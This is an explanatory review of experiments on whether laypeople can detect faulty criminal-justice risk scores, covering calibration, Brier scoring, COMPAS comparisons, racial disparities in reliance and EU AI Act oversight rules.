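# Experiments on whether laypeople can tell when a risk algorithm is wrong

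## Risk scores and what it means for one to be wrong

A risk assessment is a statistical model that estimates the probability of a bad outcome for one person, such as a new arrest, a missed court date or an unpaid loan. Courts, lenders and public agencies use these models but usually leave the decision to a judge, loan officer or caseworker, who sees the score and may depart from it. Much of the case for leaving the decision to a person assumes that they will notice when the score is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption in controlled experiments, mostly with laypeople paid to take part online. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and work from 2025 and 2026 has added to them and corrected them in places.

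Much of the disagreement about the experiments is over what it means for a probability to be wrong, which is less obvious than it seems.

### From a record to a probability

Pretrial release is the most common setting. After an arrest, a court decides whether the accused may go free until the trial, often in exchange for bail, a sum of money that serves as collateral. The judge has to estimate whether the defendant will come back to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime, not whether the defendant is guilty. The initial review usually takes a few minutes, according to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021). About two thirds of the US counties that responded to a survey cited in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reported using a statistical tool to make this estimate.

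For an experiment in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a risk tool simple enough to show how a score is produced. They started from US Department of Justice records on felony defendants in 40 large counties. They kept the 47,141 defendants who were listed as black or white and had been released before trial, since only a released defendant can miss a hearing or commit a new offence. Of these, 29.8 percent missed court or were arrested again before trial. The model takes five inputs: age, type of offence, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions and previous failures to appear. Green and Chen left out race and gender, as developers of such tools commonly do. The model combines the inputs through a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. It produces a probability, which Green and Chen rounded to the nearest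 10 percent. A score of 30 percent roughly means that about three in ten people with similar records violated the terms of their release.

Other tools forecast recidivism, a return to offending, which researchers usually measure as a new arrest or conviction. Lenders forecast default, a borrower's failure to repay as agreed. The best-known criminal justice tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product whose maker, Equivant, publishes little about how it works. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, reports that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it is close to a weighted sum of a person's characteristics.

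The usual measure of how well a tool of this sort separates people who will violate from those who won't is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen defendant who went on to violate a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Green and Chen's model reached 0.67, so it got the order wrong in about a third of such pairs. That is ordinary for the field. The 2021 systematic review by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues covered six pretrial instruments, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the range of AUC values in it as 0.64 to 0.73.

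People describe that level of performance very differently. Desmarais and colleagues call the tools' predictive validity typically good to excellent. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had once promoted the tools, dismissed their output in 2020 as "very weak guesses about the future". They disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin compare the tools with a hurried judge who doesn't have one, while the Institute compared them with the claim that they predict what people will do. A tool with an AUC of 0.67 can improve on the judge's unaided decisions and still fall far short of that claim.

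AUC also measures only the ranking, so halving every probability a tool gives would not change its AUC. Calibration concerns the percentages themselves. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 defendants with a score of 30 percent will go on to violate. Green and Chen checked their model and found it well calibrated. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

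### Three different things called an error

If a calibrated tool gives each of 100 defendants a 30 percent risk of violating the terms of release, about 30 will violate them and about 70 will not. Predicting that all 100 will comply would therefore produce about 30 mistakes. These are case-level errors, predictions that the person's actual outcome contradicts, and they occur even when the model has no flaw. When an outcome is rare, as violent crime before trial is, most warnings about it will look mistaken in hindsight. According to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, typically under 1 to 3 percent of released defendants are rearrested for a violent crime before trial. If the average is 2 percent, a defendant with four times that risk still has a 92 percent chance of no such arrest.

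An outcome can contradict a probability only after someone sets a cutoff that turns the probability into a prediction of "will" or "won't". Green and Chen set the cutoff at 50 percent when they counted false positives, which are people classified as high-risk who then do nothing wrong. A lower cutoff produces more false positives but misses fewer violators. Choosing between those two mistakes is a value judgment, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, so more data can't settle it.

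A faulty score is one that is wrong given the information available. Suppose a clerk enters eleven prior arrests for a man who has one, and the algorithm reports his risk as 60 percent instead of 20. The score is already wrong on the day of the hearing, whatever he does next. If he then misses his court date, it will look like a good prediction. Experimenters can produce the same fault by altering a score before they show it to participants.

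A tool can also be wrong for a whole group, or for a population unlike the one in its training data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that a tool which treats women's records like men's may overpredict women's reoffending. Similarly, a model from a county where 30 percent of defendants violate would give scores that are too high in a county where 15 percent do. Every score such a tool gives the mismatched group is faulty in the sense just given, but the error is rarely visible in one file and has to be found in the outcomes of many people.

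Even with those outcomes, people can disagree about whether a tool is wrong for a group, and COMPAS is the standard case. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported from Broward County, Florida, that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at about twice the rate for white defendants. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin count several later studies that found the analysis flawed and its conclusions misleading. Some of the dispute is arithmetic. Imagine a tool with only two scores, 20 and 60 percent, calibrated for both of two groups, and call 60 "high risk":

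| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored 60 percent | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Of those, no violation | 20 | 8 |
| People scored 20 percent | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Of those, no violation | 40 | 64 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60, or 33 percent | 8 of 72, or 11 percent |

Both scores mean the same thing in both groups, but a person in group A who would have kept to the terms is three times as likely to be labeled high-risk as such a person in the other group. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a tool can satisfy both standards of fairness only in highly unusual circumstances. The outcome data also have problems, because police never learn of many crimes, and the number they do learn of depends partly on how heavily they patrol an area. A "correct" prediction of rearrest may therefore partly reflect how heavily an area is policed.

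A reader could not be expected to catch some of these errors. Suppose the hundred defendants at 30 percent all have the same age, charge, arrests, convictions and missed court dates. A reader with only those five facts has a hundred identical files and cannot tell which thirty people will violate. The reader can raise or lower the estimate for everyone, but if the tool is calibrated for this kind of record, either change makes the predictions worse on average.

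Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the information available to the algorithm and to the judge. The algorithm uses recorded characteristics. A judge has those too, along with facts outside the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. An override can improve on a good score only if it draws on the extra facts and not on the noise. Most laypeople in experiments read a short written profile and see nothing of the courtroom. They may still be able to improve on the score, since a model may use its inputs badly, and Green and Chen's profiles included race and gender, which their model ignored. But the room for improvement is small. A faulty score is a fairer test of vigilance, because a careful reader could question a 60 percent risk score next to a nearly clean record.

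### Measuring predictions and reliance

To grade a prediction, many of the experiments use the Brier reward:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A prediction of 30 percent earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the event does not happen and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it does. The next table also shows the average each prediction earns for a defendant whose true risk is 30 percent.

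| Prediction | No violation | Violation | Average at a true risk of 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 30 percent | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 50 percent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70 percent | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 100 percent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

People earn the most on average by reporting the probability they believe, which is why experimenters like to base payments on this rule. For a true risk *p* and a prediction *q*, the average reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². The term *p*(1 − *p*), 0.21 in this example, is the loss due to chance, which nobody with the same information can avoid. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the loss from getting the probability wrong. Faulty scores increase this second term, whereas a sound tool's errors on individual cases are already counted in the first.

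The scale is also more compressed than it looks. In a population like Green and Chen's, someone who knew nothing about individual defendants and answered 30 percent every time would average about 0.79, and someone who always answered 50 percent would get 0.75. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between groups of participants can therefore be substantial.

The Brier reward shows how good a prediction was. How much the algorithm had to do with it is a separate matter, and for that Green and Chen use a ratio they call influence:

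influence = (aided prediction − unaided prediction) ÷ (algorithm's prediction − unaided prediction)

Suppose people estimate a 30 percent risk on their own, the algorithm gives 50 percent, and people who have seen the algorithm's figure estimate 42 percent. The estimate moved 12 points toward a score that was 20 points away, so influence is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. An influence of 0 means that the score changed nothing, and 1 means that people adopted it outright. Influence is above 1 when people overshoot the score and below 0 when they move away from it. In Green and Chen's design, the unaided and aided estimates come from two separate groups who judged the same defendants, so influence describes an average rather than one person's change of mind. When the algorithm and the unaided group nearly agree, the divisor is close to zero and the ratio becomes erratic, so Green and Chen dropped 112 of their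 500 defendants from this part of the analysis.

An algorithm's strong influence on people's decisions may be good or bad. Overreliance is following the algorithm when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Psychologists knew of versions of both long before courts used risk scores. They divide automation bias into omission errors, where people fail to notice that a system has erred, and commission errors, where they follow the system without considering contrary information. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than another person's.

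An overseer should show calibrated reliance, which means following the algorithm more in cases where it is more accurate. A reader whose influence is 0.6 in every case shows no calibrated reliance, even if 0.6 is a sensible average. A reader who moves 0.8 of the way towards accurate scores and 0.3 of the way towards inaccurate ones shows a good deal. Where advice is simply right or wrong, the related measure is discrimination, which is how much more often a person accepts correct advice than incorrect advice. All of these terms depend on what "wrong" means, which is ambiguous. If a researcher judges scores only by outcomes, a participant who accepts a well-founded risk score of 30 percent for a defendant who then absconds counts as overrelying, even though nothing in the file suggested a problem with the score.

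### Oversight as a legal requirement

Law and policy rely on the expectation that people will catch bad scores. Green and Chen observe that many proponents of risk assessments defend them by saying that judges have the final say and can tell when to rely on the prediction. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the scores came with written warnings.

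The European Union has made the expectation a general duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while those systems are in use. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a term the article itself uses.

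These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The earlier date is the relevant one for risk scores, because Annex III covers creditworthiness, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are ready. A private lender's model already in service by December 2027 will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

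Article 14 specifies what overseers must be equipped to do, but it sets no rate at which they must catch bad scores.

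## How well laypeople predict reoffending without help

A reviewer checking a risk score often has only their own reading of the same file to compare it with. Experimenters can measure how good that reading is by asking people to predict reoffending without seeing a score. In the best-known test, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) concluded that COMPAS predicted reoffending no more accurately or fairly than people with little or no experience of criminal justice.

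### The comparison with COMPAS

Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants from the Broward County records that ProPublica had used. They recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person descriptions of 50 defendants, so 20 people judged each defendant. Each description was a short paragraph giving seven facts: sex, age, the current charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges. Participants predicted, yes or no, whether the defendant would commit a crime within two years. After each answer they learned whether it was right and saw their running accuracy. They earned a dollar for finishing and five more if they got at least 65 percent right.

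Police arrested about 48 percent of these defendants again within the two years, so someone who always predicted no rearrest would have been right 52 percent of the time. The average participant was right 62 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65.2 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid then took the majority view of the 20 people who had judged each defendant. This pooled prediction was right in 67 percent of cases, which did not differ significantly from COMPAS. The claim that laypeople match COMPAS depends on this pooling. A bail hearing has one judge, so the 62 percent figure is more relevant to oversight.

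If 20 people who are each right 62 percent of the time made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 86 percent of the time. The participants' majority was right only 67 percent of the time because they read the same few facts and tended to misjudge the same defendants.

In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) reanalysed the data and found that individual accuracy ranged from 38 to 80 percent. He took this as a sign that relying on any one person is risky. But much of the spread could be luck. If 400 equally skilled people judged only 50 cases each, their accuracy should range from roughly 42 to 82 percent.

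Bansak also treated the share of the 20 people who said yes as the crowd's probability of reoffending. Measured this way, the crowd was overconfident and worse calibrated than two statistical models he fitted to the same seven facts. This is a fair criticism of using the vote share as a risk score, but it is weaker evidence about the individuals. If 20 people each think the risk is 60 percent, they will all answer yes, and the vote share will be 100 percent.

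Dressel and Farid found that a simple model with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, did nearly as well as COMPAS with its 137 inputs. Every description the participants read included both facts. In Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dressel concluded that the findings "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of predicting recidivism". The findings could equally mean that a few facts carry most of the predictive information in these records, and that people can use those facts fairly well when someone has picked them out.

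The participants' mistakes differed by the race of the person described, even though the descriptions did not mention race. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020) recalculated the error rates from individual answers and repeated the experiment with new participants. A false negative in the table is a person who reoffended but for whom a participant answered "no".

| Percent, race not shown | Original, black defendants | Original, white defendants | Repeat, black defendants | Repeat, white defendants |
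|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62.2 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 61.6 |
| False positive rate | 46.7 | 31.1 | 45.3 | 36.1 |
| False negative rate | 31.1 | 42.7 | 32.2 | 42.3 |

COMPAS also produced false positives more often for black defendants. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) found that, in test samples from these defendants, COMPAS rated as high-risk 39 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 31 percent of the white ones. Leaving race out doesn't prevent this disparity, because other facts about defendants vary with race, as do recorded outcomes. Mallari and colleagues give the reoffending rate as 57 percent for the black defendants and 37 percent for the white ones. The error rates in the original experiment imply that participants predicted reoffending for about 59 percent of black defendants and 41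 percent of white ones. These predictions were close to the overall rate in each group, but false positives were still more common for black defendants.

### Rarer outcomes and longer descriptions

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the task in the earlier study had been unusually easy. Participants got feedback after every answer, about half the people described had reoffended, and the descriptions contained little except strong predictors. Lin and colleagues varied all three conditions in experiments with 645 Mechanical Turk workers, who made 50 predictions each. The workers chose a probability on a 30-point scale and earned a bonus based on the Brier reward. To compare their results with the earlier study's, Lin and colleagues counted any probability above 50 percent as a prediction of reoffending.

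The researchers used the same 1,000 Broward County defendants for two prediction tasks, one about any new arrest and the other about an arrest for a violent crime. For participants who received feedback, the accuracy figures come from their last ten answers, after they had time to learn.

| Percent correct | Any new arrest (48 percent of defendants) | New arrest for violence (11 percent) |
|---|---|---|
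| Participants without feedback | 62 | 60 |
| Participants with feedback | 64 | 83 |
| COMPAS | 65 | 89 |
| Lin and colleagues' own model | 68 | 89 |
| Answering "no" every time | 52 | 89 |

The results in the first column reproduce the 2018 result and show that feedback accounts for little of the participants' accuracy, which fell from 64 to 62 percent without it. Mallari and colleagues also gave no feedback in a later experiment with the same defendants, and their participants were right 62.5 percent of the time.

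Feedback mattered far more when the outcome was rare. Lin and colleagues repeatedly told all participants how common violent rearrest was, but those without feedback still badly overestimated it. Their 60 percent accuracy implies that they predicted violence for between 33 and 45 percent of the people who were not rearrested for it. Participants who saw outcomes gradually learned to answer "no" more often. The 29-point gap with COMPAS should be interpreted cautiously, because it reflects participants' poor sense of the general level of risk, and a person could match the algorithm here by giving every defendant the same answer, as the table's last row shows.

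Lin and colleagues tested a separate skill, ranking people by risk, using records from two other states. The records included ratings from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a widely used tool that scores ten areas of a person's life, such as criminal history, employment and substance use. Some participants saw only age, sex and number of past arrests, while others read a longer description with a sentence on each of the ten areas.

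With the short description and no feedback, participants ranked people by risk about as well as a statistical model given the same facts. The longer description improved the model's rankings but hardly improved the participants'. In one state, 9 percent of people on probation returned to custody. The half that participants judged riskiest included 58 percent of those who returned, compared with the 50 percent expected from a random half. The figure was 74 percent for the LSI-R and 80 percent for Lin and colleagues' model. The gap was smaller in the other state, with 57 percent for participants, 62 percent for the LSI-R and 66 percent for the model.

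Participants did about equally well with and without the extra facts, which neither confused them nor helped them much. Every added sentence was relevant to reoffending, whereas a real case file also contains irrelevant and contradictory material, so prediction may still have been easier in the experiment than it is in a courtroom.

Dressel and Farid do not accept that feedback made their experiment unrealistic. They told Scientific American that professionals who make these predictions have experience that Mechanical Turk workers may lack. If so, feedback might roughly substitute for experience. But experience teaches people how common an outcome is only if they find out what happened, and Lin and colleagues point out that judges may never learn what became of the people they released or sentenced.

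### Showing the defendant's race

Telling participants the defendant's race made little difference in the 2018 experiment. A second group, which was told the race, reached a pooled accuracy of 66.5 percent. Tan and colleagues found that the crowd's ratings shifted slightly, rising about 0.14 points for black defendants and falling about 0.16 points for white ones on a ten-point scale, though the two groups contained different people.

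Mallari and colleagues wondered whether participants had overlooked race because it was only one word in a paragraph. They showed 1,600 workers the same defendants with a race label, a photograph, both or neither. The photographs came from a research collection and matched each defendant's age, race and gender. Neither the label nor the photograph had a significant effect alone. Showing both lowered the share of predictions that a defendant would reoffend from 54.7 percent, with no race information, to 53.1 percent. The change came from women's judgments of black defendants. Women predicted reoffending in 59.2 percent of these cases instead of 63.3 percent. Accuracy stayed the same, but participants made fewer false positives and more false negatives about black defendants.

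This was the opposite of what Mallari and colleagues had expected, so they ran a second experiment to separate race from the rest of the record. Another 1,600 people each judged 20 profiles three times, with the defendant presented once as black, once as white and once with no race given. They predicted reoffending in 54.0 percent of cases when the defendant was presented as black, 55.0 percent when white and 53.4 percent when no race was given. Again, only women's answers changed significantly. But giving the defendant's race raised predictions of reoffending this time, whereas it had lowered them in the first experiment. Mallari and colleagues suggest that the mixture of trials, or the "Image Unavailable" icon in the version without race, may explain the reversal. Effects of a point or two that reverse between experiments are weak evidence of how race affects judgment, in court or even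 online.

People's answers about repeated profiles agreed only 75 percent of the time on average. Some of the changes may have been reactions to race, but race affected the totals so little that many of the changes were probably inconsistency.

### Checking a score against a weaker estimate

If a reviewer's own estimate is less accurate than the score, a disagreement between them is more often the reviewer's mistake. Suppose that a tool's scores are typically 5 percentage points from the true risk and a reader's estimates are typically 20 points from it, with no connection between the two errors. The reader thinks a defendant's risk is 50 percent, and the score is 30. The share of that gap which comes from the score is, on average,

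5² ÷ (5² + 20²) = 0.06

or about 1 point out of 20. The best estimate is therefore 31 percent. A reader who splits the difference and answers 40 has made the prediction worse.

A consistent bias adds to the problem. Participants who expected violence from a third or more of the people who had no violent rearrest would think many accurate low scores were too low. Most of the errors they thought they saw would be in that direction, and most would not be real errors.

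This argument is weaker for large faults, which even a poor forecaster can notice. In the earlier example of a clerk who enters eleven arrests instead of one, the score is 40 points too high, twice the typical error of the reader imagined here. A reviewer who can see the inputs can also catch some faults without forecasting, by comparing the number of arrests with the file. Weak unaided prediction is therefore strong evidence that people can't correct moderately wrong scores, but much weaker evidence about how they handle gross errors. Experimenters have to test that by showing people altered scores.

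### Whether different mistakes would help

A less accurate predictor can still be useful if it goes wrong on different cases. In the example above, a weighted average that gave the reader's estimate 6 percent of the weight would reduce the typical error from 5 points to about 4.85. Even this small gain requires the two sets of errors to be fairly unrelated. If their correlation reaches 0.25 (the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger), the reader's estimate should get no weight. People and models that work from the same facts are likely to share many errors.

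Tan and colleagues tested this possibility on the 2018 data. They counted the crowd as predicting reoffending when at least 10 of the 20 people said yes, then grouped the defendants by whose prediction had been right.

| | Percent of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0 |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2 |
| Only the crowd right | 15.9 |
| Both wrong | 18.9 |

The laypeople and the algorithm made somewhat different mistakes. Someone who always knew which to believe would be right 81 percent of the time, far more often than either alone. But both were wrong in the other 19 percent of cases, more than the roughly 12 percent expected by chance, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time.

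To do better than a coin toss on those disagreements, a reviewer would need some sign of which prediction to trust. Tan and colleagues looked for such signs and found very little. The defendants whose outcomes COMPAS predicted correctly and those the crowd predicted correctly had similar ages and criminal records. For the disputed cases, the best model combined the defendant's characteristics with both predictions and had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Leaving out the COMPAS prediction lowered it only to 0.59. These results are for a crowd of 20, and a single reviewer's predictions would be noisier.

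This is a hard test of the objection because the participants, unlike a judge, knew nothing about a defendant beyond what was in the record. Lin and colleagues' results with longer descriptions suggest that people won't necessarily use extra facts well, but the algorithm also had access to those facts.

Two recent papers test ways to combine human and algorithmic predictions made independently, so that the individual reviewer doesn't decide when to override the algorithm. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reuses the 20,000 answers from Dressel and Farid's participants who did not see race. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses rearrest predictions from another group of laypeople.

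## The 2019 bail experiment that found biased use of an accurate score

A judge who sees a risk score can give it more weight for some defendants than for others, unlike a formula that combines a person's estimate with an algorithm's using fixed weights. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen showed laypeople the scores from their five-input bail model to see how people would use them. They expected people with the score to still predict less accurately than the model, to be unable to judge the model's accuracy or their own, and to raise their predictions more readily for black defendants and lower them more readily for white ones. They concluded that the results confirmed all three expectations, but the evidence is much stronger for the first than for the other two.

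### Predictions with and without the score

In June 2018, 601 Mechanical Turk workers completed the task. Green and Chen excluded anyone who failed an attention check or needed more than three attempts to pass a comprehension test, which left 554. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants drawn at random from a pool of 500 and estimated, in steps of ten from 0 to 100 percent, the chance that each would violate the terms of release. The profiles gave the model's five inputs plus race and gender. Green and Chen randomly assigned 304 participants to see the model's score as well, while the other 250 saw only the profile. Everyone earned $2, plus up to $2 more in proportion to their Brier rewards, and participants learned in the tutorial that honest estimates would earn them the most.

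| | People without the score | People with the score | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7 percent | 14.8 percent | 10.1 percent |

Showing people the score closed about 59 percent of the gap in reward between unaided people and the model. Participants could have closed all of it by copying the score, but 64 percent of those who saw it earned less than the model did on the same 25 defendants, and 24 percent earned more.

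Answering 30 percent for every defendant would have earned an average reward of about 0.79. Unaided participants did clearly worse than that, and participants who saw the score only about matched it. Participants also had little financial reason to work out how good the model was. A perfect prediction paid 8 cents per defendant, so the difference between the unaided average and the model's came to 10 cents over the whole task.

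In an exit survey, 156 participants described how they used the scores. About half started from the score and adjusted it, and one of these called it "an anchor point". Another 58 formed their own view first, then took the score into account. Both groups earned 0.79 on average. The ten who said they copied the score earned 0.81, the same as the model, and the nine who said they ignored it earned 0.77.

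### Judging a model without seeing outcomes

In the survey, participants also rated the model's accuracy, its fairness, its influence on them and their confidence in their own predictions, each from 1 to 5. Green and Chen compared each rating with what had happened in that person's 25 cases.

People could tell roughly how much the score had influenced them, but their other ratings were poor. The more confident people were, the lower the rewards they had earned (p = 0.019), whether or not they had seen the score. Their ratings of the model's accuracy had no significant relationship with its average reward on the defendants they had seen, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. Their ratings of its fairness also had no significant relationship with the difference between its false positive rates for black and white defendants in their batch, which Green and Chen used as a rough measure of fairness.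 Green and Chen inferred that it is unrealistic to expect judges to discern when to rely on a prediction.

This test's main weakness is that participants never learned what any defendant went on to do, so they could judge the model only by how plausible its scores looked next to the profiles. Everyone also used the same model, so its accuracy varied between participants only because they saw different defendants, and most of that variation was due to chance.

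If every defendant had a true risk of 30 percent and the model always predicted 30 percent, its average reward over 25 defendants would still depend on how many of them happened to comply. That average would have a standard deviation of about 0.037, and across 304 participants it would range from roughly 0.68 to 0.89 by chance. The range in the experiment was about as wide, so luck alone could explain it. A participant whose 25 defendants happened to suit the model could not have known this, however well they understood risk.

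The fairness test used even less data. A typical batch contained about ten black and seven white defendants who complied with their terms. One extra false positive among the ten would raise the model's false positive rate for black defendants by 10 percentage points. The test therefore compared participants' fairness ratings with a number that could depend on one or two people whose outcomes the participants never saw.

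Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make a general version of this objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can attribute poor performance to bias only if participants had enough information for an ideal reasoner to find the best answer. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast hasn't made a mistake if it stays dry. They judged that only 10 of 39 studies claiming to find flaws in AI-assisted decisions gave participants enough information in at least one condition. By this standard, the ratings of accuracy and fairness are very weak evidence of how well people can evaluate a model.

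The objection is weaker against the result on confidence. Luck over 25 cases would weaken a link between confidence and performance, but it would not tend to reverse it. Confident people may have done worse because they gave more extreme answers, which the Brier reward penalises heavily when they are wrong. Not telling participants the outcomes was also realistic, since judges may not learn them either. But the experiment cannot show whether people would use outcomes well if they had them.

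All the scores came from a well-calibrated model, and Green and Chen altered none of them. The experiment therefore tested how people use sound scores rather than whether they can spot deliberately faulty ones.

### Two measures of disparate interactions

Disparate interactions are responses to a risk assessment that raise predictions more for one group than for another. Green and Chen looked for them with two measures, which match the two common strategies in the survey. They used the influence ratio to measure how far the score moved people from the average estimate of the group that didn't see it. They also measured how often people who saw the score made predictions above or below the score.

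| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was lower than the unaided estimate | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Influence when the score was higher than the unaided estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Predictions above the score | 30.0 percent | 22.0 percent |
| Predictions equal to the score | 40.8 percent | 40.8 percent |
| Predictions below the score | 29.2 percent | 37.2 percent |

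When the score was lower than people's own estimates, it reduced their predictions equally for both groups of defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 26 percent stronger for black defendants. A larger gap between the score and people's own estimates doesn't explain this, because higher scores exceeded those estimates by an average of 11 points for both groups.

People's predictions were also, on average, 2.4 points above the score for black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants.

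Only the influence measure can show that the score introduced a bias, because only that measure compares people who saw the score with people who didn't. A participant who overestimates the risk of black defendants and ignores the score will often predict above it for them, even though the score had no effect. If the participant instead moves 60 percent of the way to the score, the score has reduced the bias, but the remaining 40 percent of the overestimate still appears as a deviation. The gap in deviations could therefore be partly or wholly the remainder of a bias that participants already had.

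### Counting a criminal record twice

Green and Chen also found that people were more likely to go above the score for defendants who were younger, faced a violent charge, or had more arrests, more convictions or a previous missed court date. When the analysis controlled for these factors, the defendant's race had no significant effect.

The model had already used all of these facts. Suppose it gives a man with six prior arrests a risk of 40 percent, and would have given him 25 percent if he had none. A reader sees the 40 percent, notices the six arrests and raises the estimate to 50 percent because of them. The arrests have raised the estimate twice, once through the model and once through the reader. Green and Chen call this double-counting.

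It can produce a racial gap even if the reader pays no attention to race. Black defendants in the pool had an average of 4.2 prior arrests, and white defendants had 2.4. A third of black defendants had previously missed a court date, compared with 19 percent of white defendants. If a reader added 10 points for everyone who had missed a date, predictions would rise by an average of 3.3 points for black defendants and 1.9 for white defendants. That 1.4-point difference is about half the gap that Green and Chen found in average deviations.

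The model was well calibrated for both races, so participants were not correcting an underestimate when they went above its score for black defendants. Green and Chen also considered whether participants had raised their predictions to allow for racial bias in arrests, which could make a black defendant's rearrest more likely. They thought this was unlikely to be important because no participant mentioned it when describing their strategy.

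Double counting and a direct reaction to race may need different remedies. Telling readers that the score already includes arrests might stop them from counting arrests twice, but it would give them no reason to stop reacting to race. The influence results contain signs of both problems. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it had more influence if the defendant was black, and also if the defendant had more prior convictions or faced a violent charge.

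### The strength of the statistical evidence

The gap in influence was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.25, so the true gap could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

The ratio also makes a small difference look large. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it raised predictions by an average of 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones. The difference is 1.2 points on a scale where participants answered in steps of ten, and it was not significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.076). Green and Chen got p = 0.003 by treating each prediction as a separate observation. That overstates the evidence, because each person made 25 predictions and about 15 people judged each defendant.

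The measure of influence divides by the difference between the score and the unaided average, so it is noisy when that difference is small. Green and Chen left out the defendants for whom the two nearly agreed, but the remaining higher scores still exceeded the unaided average by only about 11 points. Each unaided average came from about 12 people. If their estimates typically varied by 20 points, the average would be off by nearly 6 points, about half the difference being measured. The racial gap in influence was significant only among defendants whose score was about 10 points above the unaided average.

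The gap in deviations is far too large to be chance, but race has no significant effect on deviations once the analysis includes the defendant's record and age. Race may still have had an effect, since it is correlated with record and the two are hard to separate.

The score also improved predictions for both groups by nearly the same proportion, closing 59 percent of the gap in reward between unaided people and the model for black defendants and 60 percent for white defendants. Participants who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3 percent for black defendants, about twice the 9.0 percent for white defendants. The model and the unaided participants also had higher rates for black defendants, so selective use of the score explains very little of this difference. An extra rise of about one point would change the outcome only for defendants close to the level of risk at which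 a court detains people.

### Later tests of selective reliance

Green and Chen's second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), found disparate interactions in every setting and format it tested, according to their summary in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020).

The closest later replication is Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022). It is not fully independent, since Chen worked on both studies and both used the same model and recruited from the same online marketplace. Each of the 1,096 participants judged 50 defendants under one of five conditions. In one condition, 220 people gave their own estimate, then always saw the score and could revise their answer, so both estimates came from the same person. People answered in steps of ten and the scores were rounded the same way, so any disagreement between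 a first estimate and the score was at least 10 points, which largely avoids the problem of small divisors.

When the score was higher than the person's first estimate, its influence was 0.35 for black defendants and 0.27 for white defendants (p < 0.02). When the score was lower, its influence was 0.28 and 0.31, and the difference was just short of statistical significance. These results support the original finding on influence. The finding on deviations did not replicate, even though the statistical evidence for it had been much stronger in 2019. Participants' final estimates were slightly above the score for both groups, and by a little more for white defendants.

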